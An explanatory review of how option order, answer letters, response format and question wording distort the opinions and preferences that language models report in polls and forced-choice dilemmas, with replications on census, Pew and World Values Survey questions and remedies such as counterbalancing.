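# How answer format shapes the opinions and choices that language models report

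## How researchers get opinions and choices out of a language model

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. In recent years researchers have given these models opinion polls, moral dilemmas and pairs of possible outcomes to choose between, and have used the replies to describe a model's political leanings, its values, or which outcomes it prefers. Most of these questions are closed, meaning they have a fixed list of answers. The reply depends on what the options mean, but also on their order, the letters in front of them, and the response format, which is the form the answer must take (a letter, a number, the option's full text, or free text).

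Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each a choice between two courses of action that no law, contract or safety rule settles. Every item was a forced choice, meaning the model had to pick "A" or "B" and could not decline or call it a tie. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 tries. When the researchers swapped the options, it again answered "B" all 20 times, which meant choosing the other course of action. Someone who had asked in only one order would have reported a firm commitment to one value, and the order would have determined which value. Claude Fable 5, given the same dilemma, changed its letter when the options were swapped and chose the same course of action in 93% of its answers.

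Won and colleagues use the term "position lock" for the pattern in Opus, which gives the same answer letter whatever option that letter labels. They compare it to a student who marks the first option on every question without reading it. Anyone who reports what a model "thinks" has to rule out position lock first, because in a table of percentages from a single option order it looks like strong conviction.

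### From scores to a letter

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token. For a token i with score s(i), the conversion is

P(i) = exp(s(i)/τ) / Σ exp(s(j)/τ), summed over all tokens j,

where τ is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. Near zero, the model almost always emits the top-scoring token. At high values the probabilities flatten out. If a question demands a single letter, the whole "opinion" comes down to the gap between the scores of a few tokens. Suppose "A" outscores "B" by 2 at temperature 1. The odds are then about 7.4 to 1 in favour of "A", whatever produced the gap.

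The output also depends on the kind of model. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it may follow a poll question with another poll question. Developers train a base model further on requests and good replies to make an instruction-tuned model, which answers the person who wrote to it. *Look at the Text* (2024) attributes the practice of ranking answer options by probability partly to base models, which followed instructions so badly that researchers could not interpret their completions and had only the probabilities to use. Researchers then continued the practice with instruction-tuned models, even though these can simply reply.

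### Three ways to read the answer

The first method uses the first-token probability, which is the probability the model gives each answer label as the first token of its reply. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) follow what they call the de facto standard procedure. They write out the question, list the choices as A, B, C and so on, and end with "Answer:". They then take the model's probabilities for the answer letters as the next token and rescale them to sum to one. This gives a full distribution over the answers in a single pass through the model, but it requires access to the probabilities, and companies that sell models through an interface often reveal only the few highest.

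Repeated sampling does not require access to token probabilities. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 50 replies per question from each model at temperature 1, asking again whenever a reply was not one of the listed letters, and counted how often the model chose each letter. If a model always begins its reply with an answer letter, these counts estimate the first-token probabilities, with a standard error of about seven percentage points for 50 replies when the true share is one half.

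The third way lets the model write freely, after which a person or a second program sorts the reply into one of the options. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this with first-token probabilities, using six instruction-tuned models and 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center polls. The two methods gave different answers 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% of the time for the largest. Part of the gap came from refusals, and part from replies that open with "Sure" or some other preamble, so that the first token is not an answer. The prompt could also distort the first-token result. When Wang and colleagues included a dummy example whose answer was "C", the first-token method gave "C" about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 chat model, against 32% under a plain instruction to start with a letter. The written answers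 were spread more evenly across the options. All six models are now old, and their mismatch rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the reason for the mismatch remains, because first-token probabilities still describe only the first token of a reply.

The method used to get an answer from a model also changes how much the order and format of the options matter. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models had to predict how a described person had answered a political survey, rather than give their own views. Each question was posed in four versions, with options lettered or written out in full, and in original or reversed order. The paper measured agreement across the four versions with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance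 agreement. Among the larger models, kappa was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the model was forced to output one valid option, and 0.76 when it answered in free text that was sorted afterwards.

A researcher can ask a model for reasons before its answer, and developers now also train models to write out a long chain of reasoning by default. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Ahnert and colleagues found that requiring reasons before the choice slightly lowered agreement, to 0.69, and did not consistently bring predictions closer to the human answers. Won and colleagues, working with newer models, found a large effect. When a client restricted DeepSeek-V4-Flash to answering with a single letter, the model gave the same letter in both option orders on all 18 dilemmas. With reasoning on, it did so on 22% of them. For Opus, the share was 61% through Anthropic's command-line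 client, 39% through the raw programming interface with reasoning still off, and 22% with reasoning on. So some of Opus's improvement came from changing the software around the model rather than from reasoning.

### Names for the biases

Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list, as when a model picks whichever option comes first, even if it is labeled "C". The resulting change in the answers is called an order effect. Label bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its letter or number, as when a model answers "A" even if the option marked A comes last. Acquiescence bias is a tendency to agree or say yes whatever the statement says, so that a model endorses "taxes should rise" and, in a separate conversation, "taxes should fall". On a five-point rating scale, a model with midpoint bias gives every item a 3, and one with endpoint bias gives 1s and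 5s whatever the item says.

In an ordinary question "A" always comes first, so a model's preference for a letter (label bias) can't be distinguished from a preference for a position (position bias). Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, using exam questions, which have right answers. They measured how much a model's success at finding the right answer varied with that answer's letter, as a standard deviation in percentage points. For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on a large general-knowledge benchmark, this was 5.5. Shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be marked "C" and the second "A", leaves only label bias, and the figure was 5.1. Removing the letters and asking for the option's text leaves only position bias, and the figure fell to 1.0. Nearly all of that model's unevenness therefore came from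 the letters. But in llama-30B, an early open model from Meta, a good deal of position bias remained after the letters were removed.

Models also differ in which option position they favour. In the four-option tests of *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and LLaMA series leaned towards the first option, and Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro towards the last. With five options, GPT-3.5 Turbo also shifted towards the end of the list. A correction designed for one model and list length may therefore fail for another.

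### What pollsters already knew

Survey researchers found most of these effects in people decades ago. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes two standard order effects. People who fill in a questionnaire themselves tend to choose options near the top of a list (primacy), while people who hear the list over the telephone tend to choose the options they heard last (recency). The psychologist Jon Krosnick attributed such patterns to satisficing, in which respondents who don't want to weigh every option settle for the first acceptable one. On paper that is near the top of the list, and on the telephone it is whatever they still remember. He counted ready agreement with any reasonable-sounding statement, known as acquiescence, as another form of satisficing. To avoid acquiescence, Pew advises replacing agree-disagree questions with a choice between two opposed statements,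 which is one reason pollsters think well of forced choices.

Response format also changes people's answers. After the 2008 US presidential election, 58% of voters chose the economy as their main issue when it was on a list, and 35% named it when they had no list.

Pollsters deal with order effects by varying the order of the options across respondents. Pew Research Center randomizes many of its lists. When the options have a natural order, as in a question that runs from "legal in all cases" to "illegal in all cases", it reverses the scale for half the sample. Pew notes that this only spreads the bias evenly over the answers and does not remove it. That is often enough for a poll, since the result is an average over thousands of people who each saw one order. Unlike a person, a language model carries no memory from one fresh conversation to the next, so a researcher can ask the same model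 the same question with the options in every order and see what changes.

### Content and tilt

A small piece of arithmetic separates what a model favours from how it leans towards a letter. Take two options, x and y. Let u be how much the model favours x over y on content, and let b be its tilt towards the letter A, both in the units of the scores above. When x stands behind A, the score for "A" exceeds the score for "B" by u + b, and at temperature 1

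P(answer "A" when x is A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u + b))).

When the options swap places, the gap in favour of "A" becomes b − u, because the content now counts toward "B". If u = 0 and b = 2, the model answers "A" 88% of the time in both orders, so a researcher who asked only with x as option A would see 88% for x and mistake it for a strong preference. Since option A is also always listed first, b combines label bias and position bias, which is fine if the aim is only to remove both.

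*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) estimates essentially these two numbers. The models choose between investment portfolios, for instance one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. Buchanan and Foster explain the score gap by the differences in return and risk, plus a constant, b, for whichever portfolio carries the letter A. They also run a purer test with the same portfolio behind both letters, so u is zero by construction and any departure from an even split is tilt.

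Buchanan and Foster use a random utility model, a statistical model that gives each outcome a score with noise and predicts choices from the differences between scores. Economists have long fitted such models to people, whose scores cannot be observed. Buchanan and Foster show that drawing a token by the probability formula above is mathematically the same thing, with the logit as the score and the temperature setting the amount of noise. They read the scores directly in open-weight models and infer them from repeated samples in closed ones. The equivalence holds for any logits, including those of a position-locked model, so it is not evidence that a model has stable preferences. They test for stability separately and find that moving an option within a menu can change the value a model attaches to it.

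The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means asking the same question with the options in every order (or a random order) and averaging the answers. Two options have two orders, but six have 720, so running every order soon becomes impractical. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran every order for up to six options and at most 5,000 orders for longer lists. Zheng and colleagues rotate the list one step at a time, so n options need only n prompts and each option appears once with each letter.

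The averaging method also affects the result. The table shows the share of answers that pick x in each order, the plain average of the two shares, and the share obtained by averaging the score gaps first and then converting that average to a share.

| u | b | x chosen when x is "A" | x chosen when x is "B" | Average of shares | Average of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
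| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 73% |

The first two rows look the same if the options are shown in only one order. In the third row, the model prefers x and would choose it 73% of the time without any tilt. Averaging the shares from the two orders gives 61%, but averaging the scores gives the correct 73%, because b is added in one order and subtracted in the other. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) extends this to any number of options. If an option's score is the sum of a content part and a position part, averaging over rotations in log space cancels the position part exactly. The report also notes that the sum is an approximation, since options in a prompt influence one another and it matters which ones are next to each other.

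Most studies average shares or count wins, so a strong tilt towards one position pulls their results towards the middle. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asks models which of two attributes a future update should improve, and counts a pair as a tie if the model chooses different attributes in the two orders, so position-sensitive models drift towards 50%. An even split, or u = 0, can mean that the model is indifferent (has no preference between the options), that it has not engaged with them, or, after averaging, that it is locked to one position. Some researchers therefore add a neutral option, such as "no preference", "equal" or "it depends", beside the substantive ones.

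### Two kinds of claim

Researchers use these readings to support two kinds of claim. The first is an opinion claim, which says that a model leans a certain way on some issue or that its answers resemble those of a certain group of people. Santurkar and colleagues started much of this work in 2023, when they compared models' answer distributions on US opinion polls with those of American demographic groups. Durmus and colleagues did the same with surveys from many countries. These comparisons depend on how spread out the answers are as well as on which answer leads. The common measure of spread is normalized entropy, which runs from 0 (always the same option) to 1 (uniform). For n options with shares p(i), it is −Σ p(i) log p(i) divided by log n. The model with u = 0 and b = 2 scores 0.53 when read in one order and 1 after counterbalancing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show how much a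 tilt can change an opinion claim. On the US census question about a person's sex, reversing "male" and "female" makes GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, seem to represent a population with far too many women, while the standard order suggests the opposite.

A stronger claim is that a model has utilities, meaning that its preferences are consistent enough for a single scale of worth to sum up its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim of this kind in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these in pairs to 23 models and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They then fitted a random utility model to the choices, in which each outcome has its own average worth and variance. In the largest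 models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x). From this and the good fit of the utilities, they concluded that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". They asked every pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a pair on which a model always replied "A" counted as an even split between the two outcomes.

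## The US census questionnaire put to 43 models

Two papers popularised the claim that a model's answers resemble those of a particular group of people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compiled OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls on subjects from guns to privacy. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, read the answers from first-token probabilities, and compared them with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison across countries. They tested one Anthropic model on GlobalOpinionQA, their set of 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey.

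Both teams needed a number for how alike two sets of answers are. For a question with N ordered options, Santurkar and colleagues used

similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement (probability times number of steps along the scale) that turns one distribution into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. They averaged the scores over all questions and called the result alignment. Durmus and colleagues used a different distance that ignores the order of the options.

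Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were closest to lower-income people, political moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were closer to liberal, well-off and well-educated people, and every model matched people over 65 and the widowed poorly. Durmus and colleagues found that the Anthropic model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. Both teams looked to training for the cause. The models had learned from internet text, much of it English, and from the ratings of crowd workers, of whom OpenAI had hired almost none over 65. Neither team claimed that a model holds opinions of its own, and Durmus and colleagues warned that these surveys were not designed for language models.

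If training is the cause, models with different training should resemble different groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that they mostly don't.

### Twenty-five questions with known answers

The test used the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau questionnaire on topics such as sex, age, health insurance, work and income. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose 25 of its questions, turned the numerical ones into ranges, and compared the models' answers with the 2019 answers of about 3.2 million people. Census questions suit this purpose because the distribution of answers varies widely from one question to another, and a model that reproduced the population would have to vary in the same way. For example, Americans split almost evenly on sex, but nearly all answer "no" when asked whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months.

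The 43 models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters and included base and instruction-tuned versions. The oldest was GPT-2 and the newest were Llama 3 and GPT-4. With the options in the survey's own order, the normalized entropy of a base model's answers, a measure of their spread, hardly changed from question to question. It was about the same for the questions on sex, health insurance and giving birth. Across base models, it rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

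The models' tendency to answer "A" accounted for most of this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reordered the answers while keeping the letters alphabetical, and measured how far the share of "A" replies was from an equal share (one half for two options, one quarter for four). The difference was substantial for all the models. Those with a few billion parameters or fewer came close to always giving the same letter, regardless of which answer it labelled. Instruction tuning did not reduce the tendency to answer "A".

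That test could not separate label bias from position bias. A follow-up on five families of open models varied the two independently, so that "B. Male" could appear above "A. Female". The researchers collected 3,000 responses per model and question, then checked whether each letter and each position received an equal share. On most questions, neither the letters nor the positions did. Label bias was more widespread and persisted in the larger models, while position bias weakened more with size. With 3,000 responses, even a small departure from equal shares is statistically significant, so the number of affected questions shows how common the biases are, not how strong. The measured pull towards "A" was also usually stronger than the pull towards the top of the list.

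Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favour "A" because it often begins English sentences. They replaced the label "B" with "I", which is an even more common first word, and the small models then favoured "I". Next they tried labels that are about equally common in English, starting with R, S and N. Label bias became somewhat less frequent, but position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, grew substantially, so choosing equally common letters doesn't solve the problem.

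After counterbalancing, base models of every size had a normalized entropy of about 1 on every question, meaning their answers were spread almost evenly across the options. The earlier differences between them had come almost entirely from the answers' letter labels and positions in the list. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were generally still more even than those in the census.

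They also did not move consistently towards the census. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as a model puts probability on answers that people rarely give. Every model was closer to a uniform distribution than to the population of the US or of any single state. GPT-4 came nearest to the human answers, but it was closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions. Instruction tuning clearly reduced the distance only in the largest models. The pattern held when the researchers tried eight other wordings of the prompt on the open models, including an instruction to answer as if living in a US household.

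### Why an even model resembles an even group

A model that answers evenly will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose 55% of one group, 90% of a second and 10% of a third say yes to a yes-or-no question. With two options, the similarity measure of Santurkar and colleagues reduces to 1 minus the gap between the model's share of "yes" and the group's, so a model that says yes half the time scores 0.95 with the first group and 0.60 with the other two.

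| Group | Says yes | Similarity to a model at 50% yes | Similarity to a model at 70% yes | Similarity to a model at 80% yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 55% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Agreeing | 90% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Opposed | 10% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The model at 50% is closest to the divided group by a wide margin, and it is equally close to the agreeing and opposed groups, although those two disagree about as much as groups can. For such a model the score is 1 − |g − 0.5|, where g is the group's share of "yes". This depends only on the group, so random yes/no answers at even odds would rank the groups in the same order. Averaging over hundreds of questions doesn't help, because the average measures how evenly each group splits.

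The same problem affects a model with a real but mild opinion. At 70% yes, it still scores higher with the divided group than with the agreeing group, and this reverses only above 72.5%.

The ranking also does not depend on counterbalancing. Suppose a model has no preference on content but answers "A" 70% of the time, and the popular answer is labeled "A" on half the questions and "B" on the other half. The model is again more similar to the more evenly split group, with an average similarity of 0.80 to a group that always splits 55 to 45 and 0.60 to one that always splits 90 to 10.

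In the census data, every model's similarity to a subgroup rose with the entropy of that subgroup's answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the correlation strong and plot it as a straight line, but they give no coefficient in the text. The trend appeared both before and after counterbalancing. Counterbalancing did change the ranking of the models, and it removed most of the differences between them.

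They then applied the two 2023 measures to the surveys those papers had used and found the same linear relationship. The American polls had about 1,500 questions and 60 groups, and the international ones had about 2,300 questions and 60 national populations. In the American polls, low-income people, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics gave the answers closest to uniform within income, ideology and religion. People over 65 and the widowed gave the answers furthest from uniform within age and marital status. Santurkar and colleagues had listed these groups as the best and worst represented by base models, respectively, but a model answering at random would have produced much the same list.

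Santurkar and colleagues had checked their results by shuffling the answer options, and the results held. Shuffling guards against a bias towards a particular answer letter, but it cannot change which groups' answers are evenly split, so the ranking would stay the same even if the model had no leaning at all.

The explanation is weaker for instruction-tuned models. Santurkar and colleagues saw the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people in OpenAI's models, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left out of their opinion-poll runs because of the cost. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write only that the shift "could be an artifact of systematic biases". One of the OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, which is far from uniform. If it chose the same option whatever order the options were listed in, uniform answers can't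 explain which groups it resembled. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers matched the most common views of liberals and moderates, which they described as close to a caricature of those groups.

Three open models, Llama 2 70B Chat and the two instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, also broke the pattern on the American polls before counterbalancing. Their initial training used the most computing power of any models in that test. The entropy explanation may therefore hold less well as models improve, but three cases are weak evidence. The Anthropic model in GlobalOpinionQA was not among the 43, so the census study applies to that result only by analogy. The Anthropic model's answers were also far from even on some questions. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose the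 economy.

### What the even answers could mean

The census questions can't show that the models have no opinions, because none of them is about opinions. "What is this person's sex?" has no right answer when no person is described, and 50-50 is a sensible reply. But anyone who knows roughly how common it is to give birth in a given year would put most of the probability on "no" when asked whether the person did so in the past year. An even split on that question means that the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters don't reproduce the population. On opinion polls an even split is harder to interpret, because a model that always picks the same answer position also produces one when the order of the options is counterbalanced.

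Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separately tested whether models can stand in for a population. They had each model fill in the whole questionnaire, one question at a time, with a summary of its earlier answers in the prompt. This gave 100,000 artificial respondents per model, or 500 for GPT-4. They then trained a classifier to tell the artificial respondents from real ones, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time for every model. On a 2016 election survey, it succeeded at least 99% of the time. The test is demanding because a classifier can use any flaw, including odd combinations of age, job and income that would not matter to someone who only wanted the overall percentages. Still, the results rule out treating the models' completed questionnaires as a substitute for census records.

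The method of reading the answer may also be at fault. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) includes a test with a biased coin whose chance of heads is stated. The probability a model gives to the letter for heads should equal that chance, but it was far off. The paper also finds that a model may be able to write down a distribution without being able to produce answers in those proportions. A model could therefore state correctly how rare it is to have given birth in the past year and still give the two letters nearly equal probabilities.

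Later studies often have models write the percentages directly. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which covers nine tasks of this kind, written percentages tended to match human answers better than repeated sampling did. The main exceptions were models built specifically to imitate human behaviour. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when it wrote the percentages.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) scored 45 models on predicting how described groups of people had answered questions from 20 data sets. Base models' predictions came from their first-token probabilities, and instruction-tuned models wrote theirs as percentages. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a flat guess that gives every option the same share scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, so its error was about 60% of the flat guess's. Most models scored under 20, the best base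 model scored 15.90, and ten models did worse than the flat guess.

This is better than the census result, but the two studies measured different things. Hu and colleagues asked models to predict a named group's answers, and measured whether the predictions were closer to the human answers than a uniform guess was. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured whether the distribution of a model's own answers was closer to the human distribution or to a uniform one. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, and Hu and colleagues report that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predictions were closer to uniform than to the human answers. They also found that instruction tuning helped on questions where people mostly agree and hurt on questions where people are divided.

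### Newer models, and a study that found the opposite

All 43 models in the census study date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is in *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), which ranked 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey by how closely their answers matched the percentages written by OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model with almost no Mongolian text in its training data. Mongolia came second, about level with the United States. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolians' survey answers being spread almost evenly across the options, though they do not rule out that the model's views really are closer to Mongolian ones. The test covers only one model, but the effect has now appeared in a newer model and with a different way of reading the answer.

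For OLMo and two open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, the written percentages were more evenly spread than the human answers, with an average entropy between 0.83 and 0.87 against 0.766. The first-token probabilities of the answer letters were more concentrated than the human answers, with an entropy of only 0.17 to 0.51. This concentration might reflect a firm view or position lock.

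More even distributions scored higher on similarity here too. When the models had to answer as a typical person from a given country, written percentages scored 0.843 to 0.875 for similarity and first-token probabilities scored 0.765 to 0.804. The gain came from the shape of the distribution, since the two methods' top answers were about equally close to the top human answer. The methods disagreed on the top answer for 37% of questions, so a researcher who relies on written percentages may report a leading opinion that the model would not pick if it had to choose.

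A similar doubt applies to a result in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was about equally similar to each of the six countries it matched best, which the paper interprets as the model expressing an average cross-country view. But answers spread fairly evenly across the options would also score about the same against several countries that resemble each other, so the result is weak evidence about the model's outlook without a comparison with a uniform baseline.

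The sociological study *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) found nearly the reverse of the census result. On any given topic, the models' answers were strongly biased and varied little, clustering around one position where human respondents differ. The direction of the bias changed randomly between topics. The study concludes that models cannot yet replace people in opinion research, and that critics who blame social bias in the models are right to be wary but probably for the wrong reason. If the bias has no consistent direction, it does not reflect the views of any one social group. Santurkar and colleagues had found something similar in 2023, when OpenAI's models gave generally liberal answers but were closer to conservatives on religion.

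Position lock could explain both findings, though they seem to conflict. If the answers were always listed in the same order, a model locked on "A" would seem to hold views that vary haphazardly from topic to topic, depending on which answer was listed as "A". After counterbalancing, its answers would be evenly split on every topic. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing a rating scale moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. A real bias on a topic would remain when the order changed. To tell whether machine bias comes from the topics or the letters, researchers can ask every question in more than one order and report the results for each order before averaging them.

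## Classic question-wording experiments repeated on language models

People also change their answers when a pollster reorders the options or rewords the question. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might have picked up the same habits. If so, order effects would not be a reason to avoid using models in place of human respondents, and might even be a reason to use them. Tjuatja and colleagues tested this in 2023 by repeating classic survey-wording experiments on nine models.

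### How far wording moves people

Survey researchers measure a wording effect with a split ballot, in which they randomly divide a sample, give each half a different version of a question, and compare the answers. Donald Rugg described a well-known example in *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941). One group of Americans was asked "Do you think the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy?" Another group was asked the same question with "allow" in place of "forbid". In the first group 46% wanted to forbid the speeches, while in the second 62% did not want to allow them. Not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it, so the verb alone moved the answers by 16 points. Hippler and Schwarz, in *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (1986), traced the gap to people without a strong view, who tend to answer "no" to either question.

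Schuman and Presser ran many more split ballots for *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). When they offered "no opinion" as an explicit answer, about a fifth more of the sample typically chose it. Offering a middle option often raised its share by 10 to 20 points. In a test of acquiescence, 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 57% of the other group agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Reordering the options usually has a smaller effect. The survey research cited in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* generally finds modest order effects in people.

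### The 2023 experiments

Tjuatja and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from Pew's polls and wrote a second version of each that differed in one feature. They used five kinds of change:

- reversing the order of the options
- switching between an odd and an even number of options, which adds or removes a middle answer
- adding a "don't know" option
- replacing "allow" with "forbid", as in Rugg's pair
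- rewording the question so that it invites agreement

The nine models were Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), each as a base model and as a chat model, plus Solar, an instruction-tuned model built on Llama 2, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model answered both versions of a question 50 times. For each kind of change, the researchers picked the answer that the change should make more or less popular among people, and averaged how much its share changed over all the questions of that type.

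Some shifts were far larger than any in the human experiments. Reversing the options shifted Llama 2 7B's answers by about 25 points and Llama 2 13B's by about 46, so the larger base model was less stable. Switching between "allow" and "forbid" shifted Llama 2 7B's answers by about 60 points, nearly four times the gap Rugg found in people.

An effect that large probably has a different cause from the human one. A model that answered "yes" to every question would always forbid the speeches and never refuse to allow them. That 100-point gap runs in the opposite direction from Rugg's, where undecided people say "no". A model that always chose "A" would produce the same gap if "A" always stood for "yes". Base models of about this size came close to always choosing "A" in the census study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

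For the acquiescence condition, the researchers reworded 176 questions with phrases such as "wouldn't you agree". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objects that this wording already pushes the respondent to say yes.

Tjuatja and colleagues found that the models generally did not respond to these changes as people do. The mismatch tended to be greater in models trained further after the base stage. Meta and OpenAI have since replaced all of these models several times, so the figures are out of date. The study's design remains more useful, mainly because it includes a control condition.

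### Typos as a control

A model's answers could shift in the same direction as people's by accident. To check for this, Tjuatja and colleagues also introduced typing errors, scrambled the letters inside words, or swapped pairs of letters in the questions. People read such text with little trouble, so these changes should not affect their answers. The models' answers changed anyway, including those of some models that had shifted in the same direction as people under the real wording changes.

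If swapping a few letters in a question shifts a model's answers about as much as changing "allow" to "forbid" does, the shift between "allow" and "forbid" is weak evidence of a human-like bias. Researchers can attribute that shift to the meaning of the words only if it is larger than the shift caused by typos.

What the typo result implies depends on why someone is polling the model. Pollsters would like to test a draft questionnaire on a model before paying human respondents, which requires the model's answers to change when people's would and stay the same when people's would. A model whose answers shift with typos but not with "forbid" would miss the wording problems pollsters are looking for and flag spelling mistakes that wouldn't matter to respondents. For researchers who want to know the model's own opinion, it is good if the model gives the same opinion whether the question says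 "allow" or "forbid", and only the typo result is a problem.

Typos aren't a perfectly neutral control for a model. A misspelled word often breaks into several unfamiliar tokens, so a typo that a person barely notices gives the model a noticeably different input. That explains why typos might matter, but a preference that depends on correct spelling is still fragile.

### Uncertainty and the size of the shift

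Hippler and Schwarz found that wording mainly affects people who have no firm view. A simple calculation gives a similar result for models, in that the same tilt towards an answer letter changes their choices most when they are undecided. Let u again be how much a model favours one of two options on content, and let b, its tilt towards the letter "A", be a mild 0.5. With u = 0, the model picks the option 62% of the time when it is labelled "A" and 38% when it is labelled "B", a shift of 24 points. With u = 2, the two shares are 92% and 82%. With u = 5, they are 99.6% and 98.9%, and 50 replies would almost never be enough to detect the difference.

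Low entropy in a single option order predicts a small shift when the options are swapped only if the model's certainty comes from their content. A model that chooses by position also looks certain in a single order. With no content preference (u = 0) and a strong position tilt (b = 5), swapping the options changes the probability of choosing a given option by almost 99 percentage points.

The correlation between a model's uncertainty and how far its answers shift is hard to interpret, because its expected sign depends on how strongly the model favors an answer position. The correlation should be positive for a model with a mild position preference and varied opinions, since its least certain answers move most, but negative for a model that nearly always picks the same position. Tjuatja and colleagues computed such correlations, and revised the figures between their preprint and the published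 paper.

### The World Values Survey repeat

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) is the closest repeat of the design. It used 62 World Values Survey questions about values and norms, covering ten themes, with scales of three to ten points. Nine instruction-tuned models, the newest from 2024, answered each question in its original form and in eleven altered forms, 25 times per form, for a total of 167,400 interviews. The prompt required the model to pick one listed option and reply only with its label. Without that instruction, the models rarely gave a usable answer.

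One question asks how far the respondent trusts their family, with the answers "Trust completely", "Trust somewhat", "Do not trust very much", "Do not trust at all" and "Don't know". The version with typing errors begins "Could you zell me whether you trust people from this froup". Other versions reversed the scale, removed "Don't know", added or removed a middle answer, replaced five words with synonyms, or paraphrased the whole question. One version added that the answer was very important to the research and that the model had better not refuse.

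Rupprecht and colleagues measured the share of questions on which a model's 25 replies had exactly the same distribution before and after a change. The table gives this share for five of the models.

| Model | Scale reversed | Neighbouring-key typos | Two letters swapped | Question paraphrased | "Don't know" removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 66% | 73% | 53% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 56% | 76% | 61% | 73% |
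| Mistral 7B | 68% | 60% | 65% | 53% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 21% | 31% | 15% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 11% |

Typing errors affected Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers to slightly more questions than reversing the whole scale did, repeating the 2023 pattern. Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. The Llama family's results fit that conclusion well, but Mistral 7B was about as robust to most of these changes as Llama 3.3 70B, which has ten times as many parameters. Nearly all the models also gave less stable answers on ten-point scales than on four-point ones.

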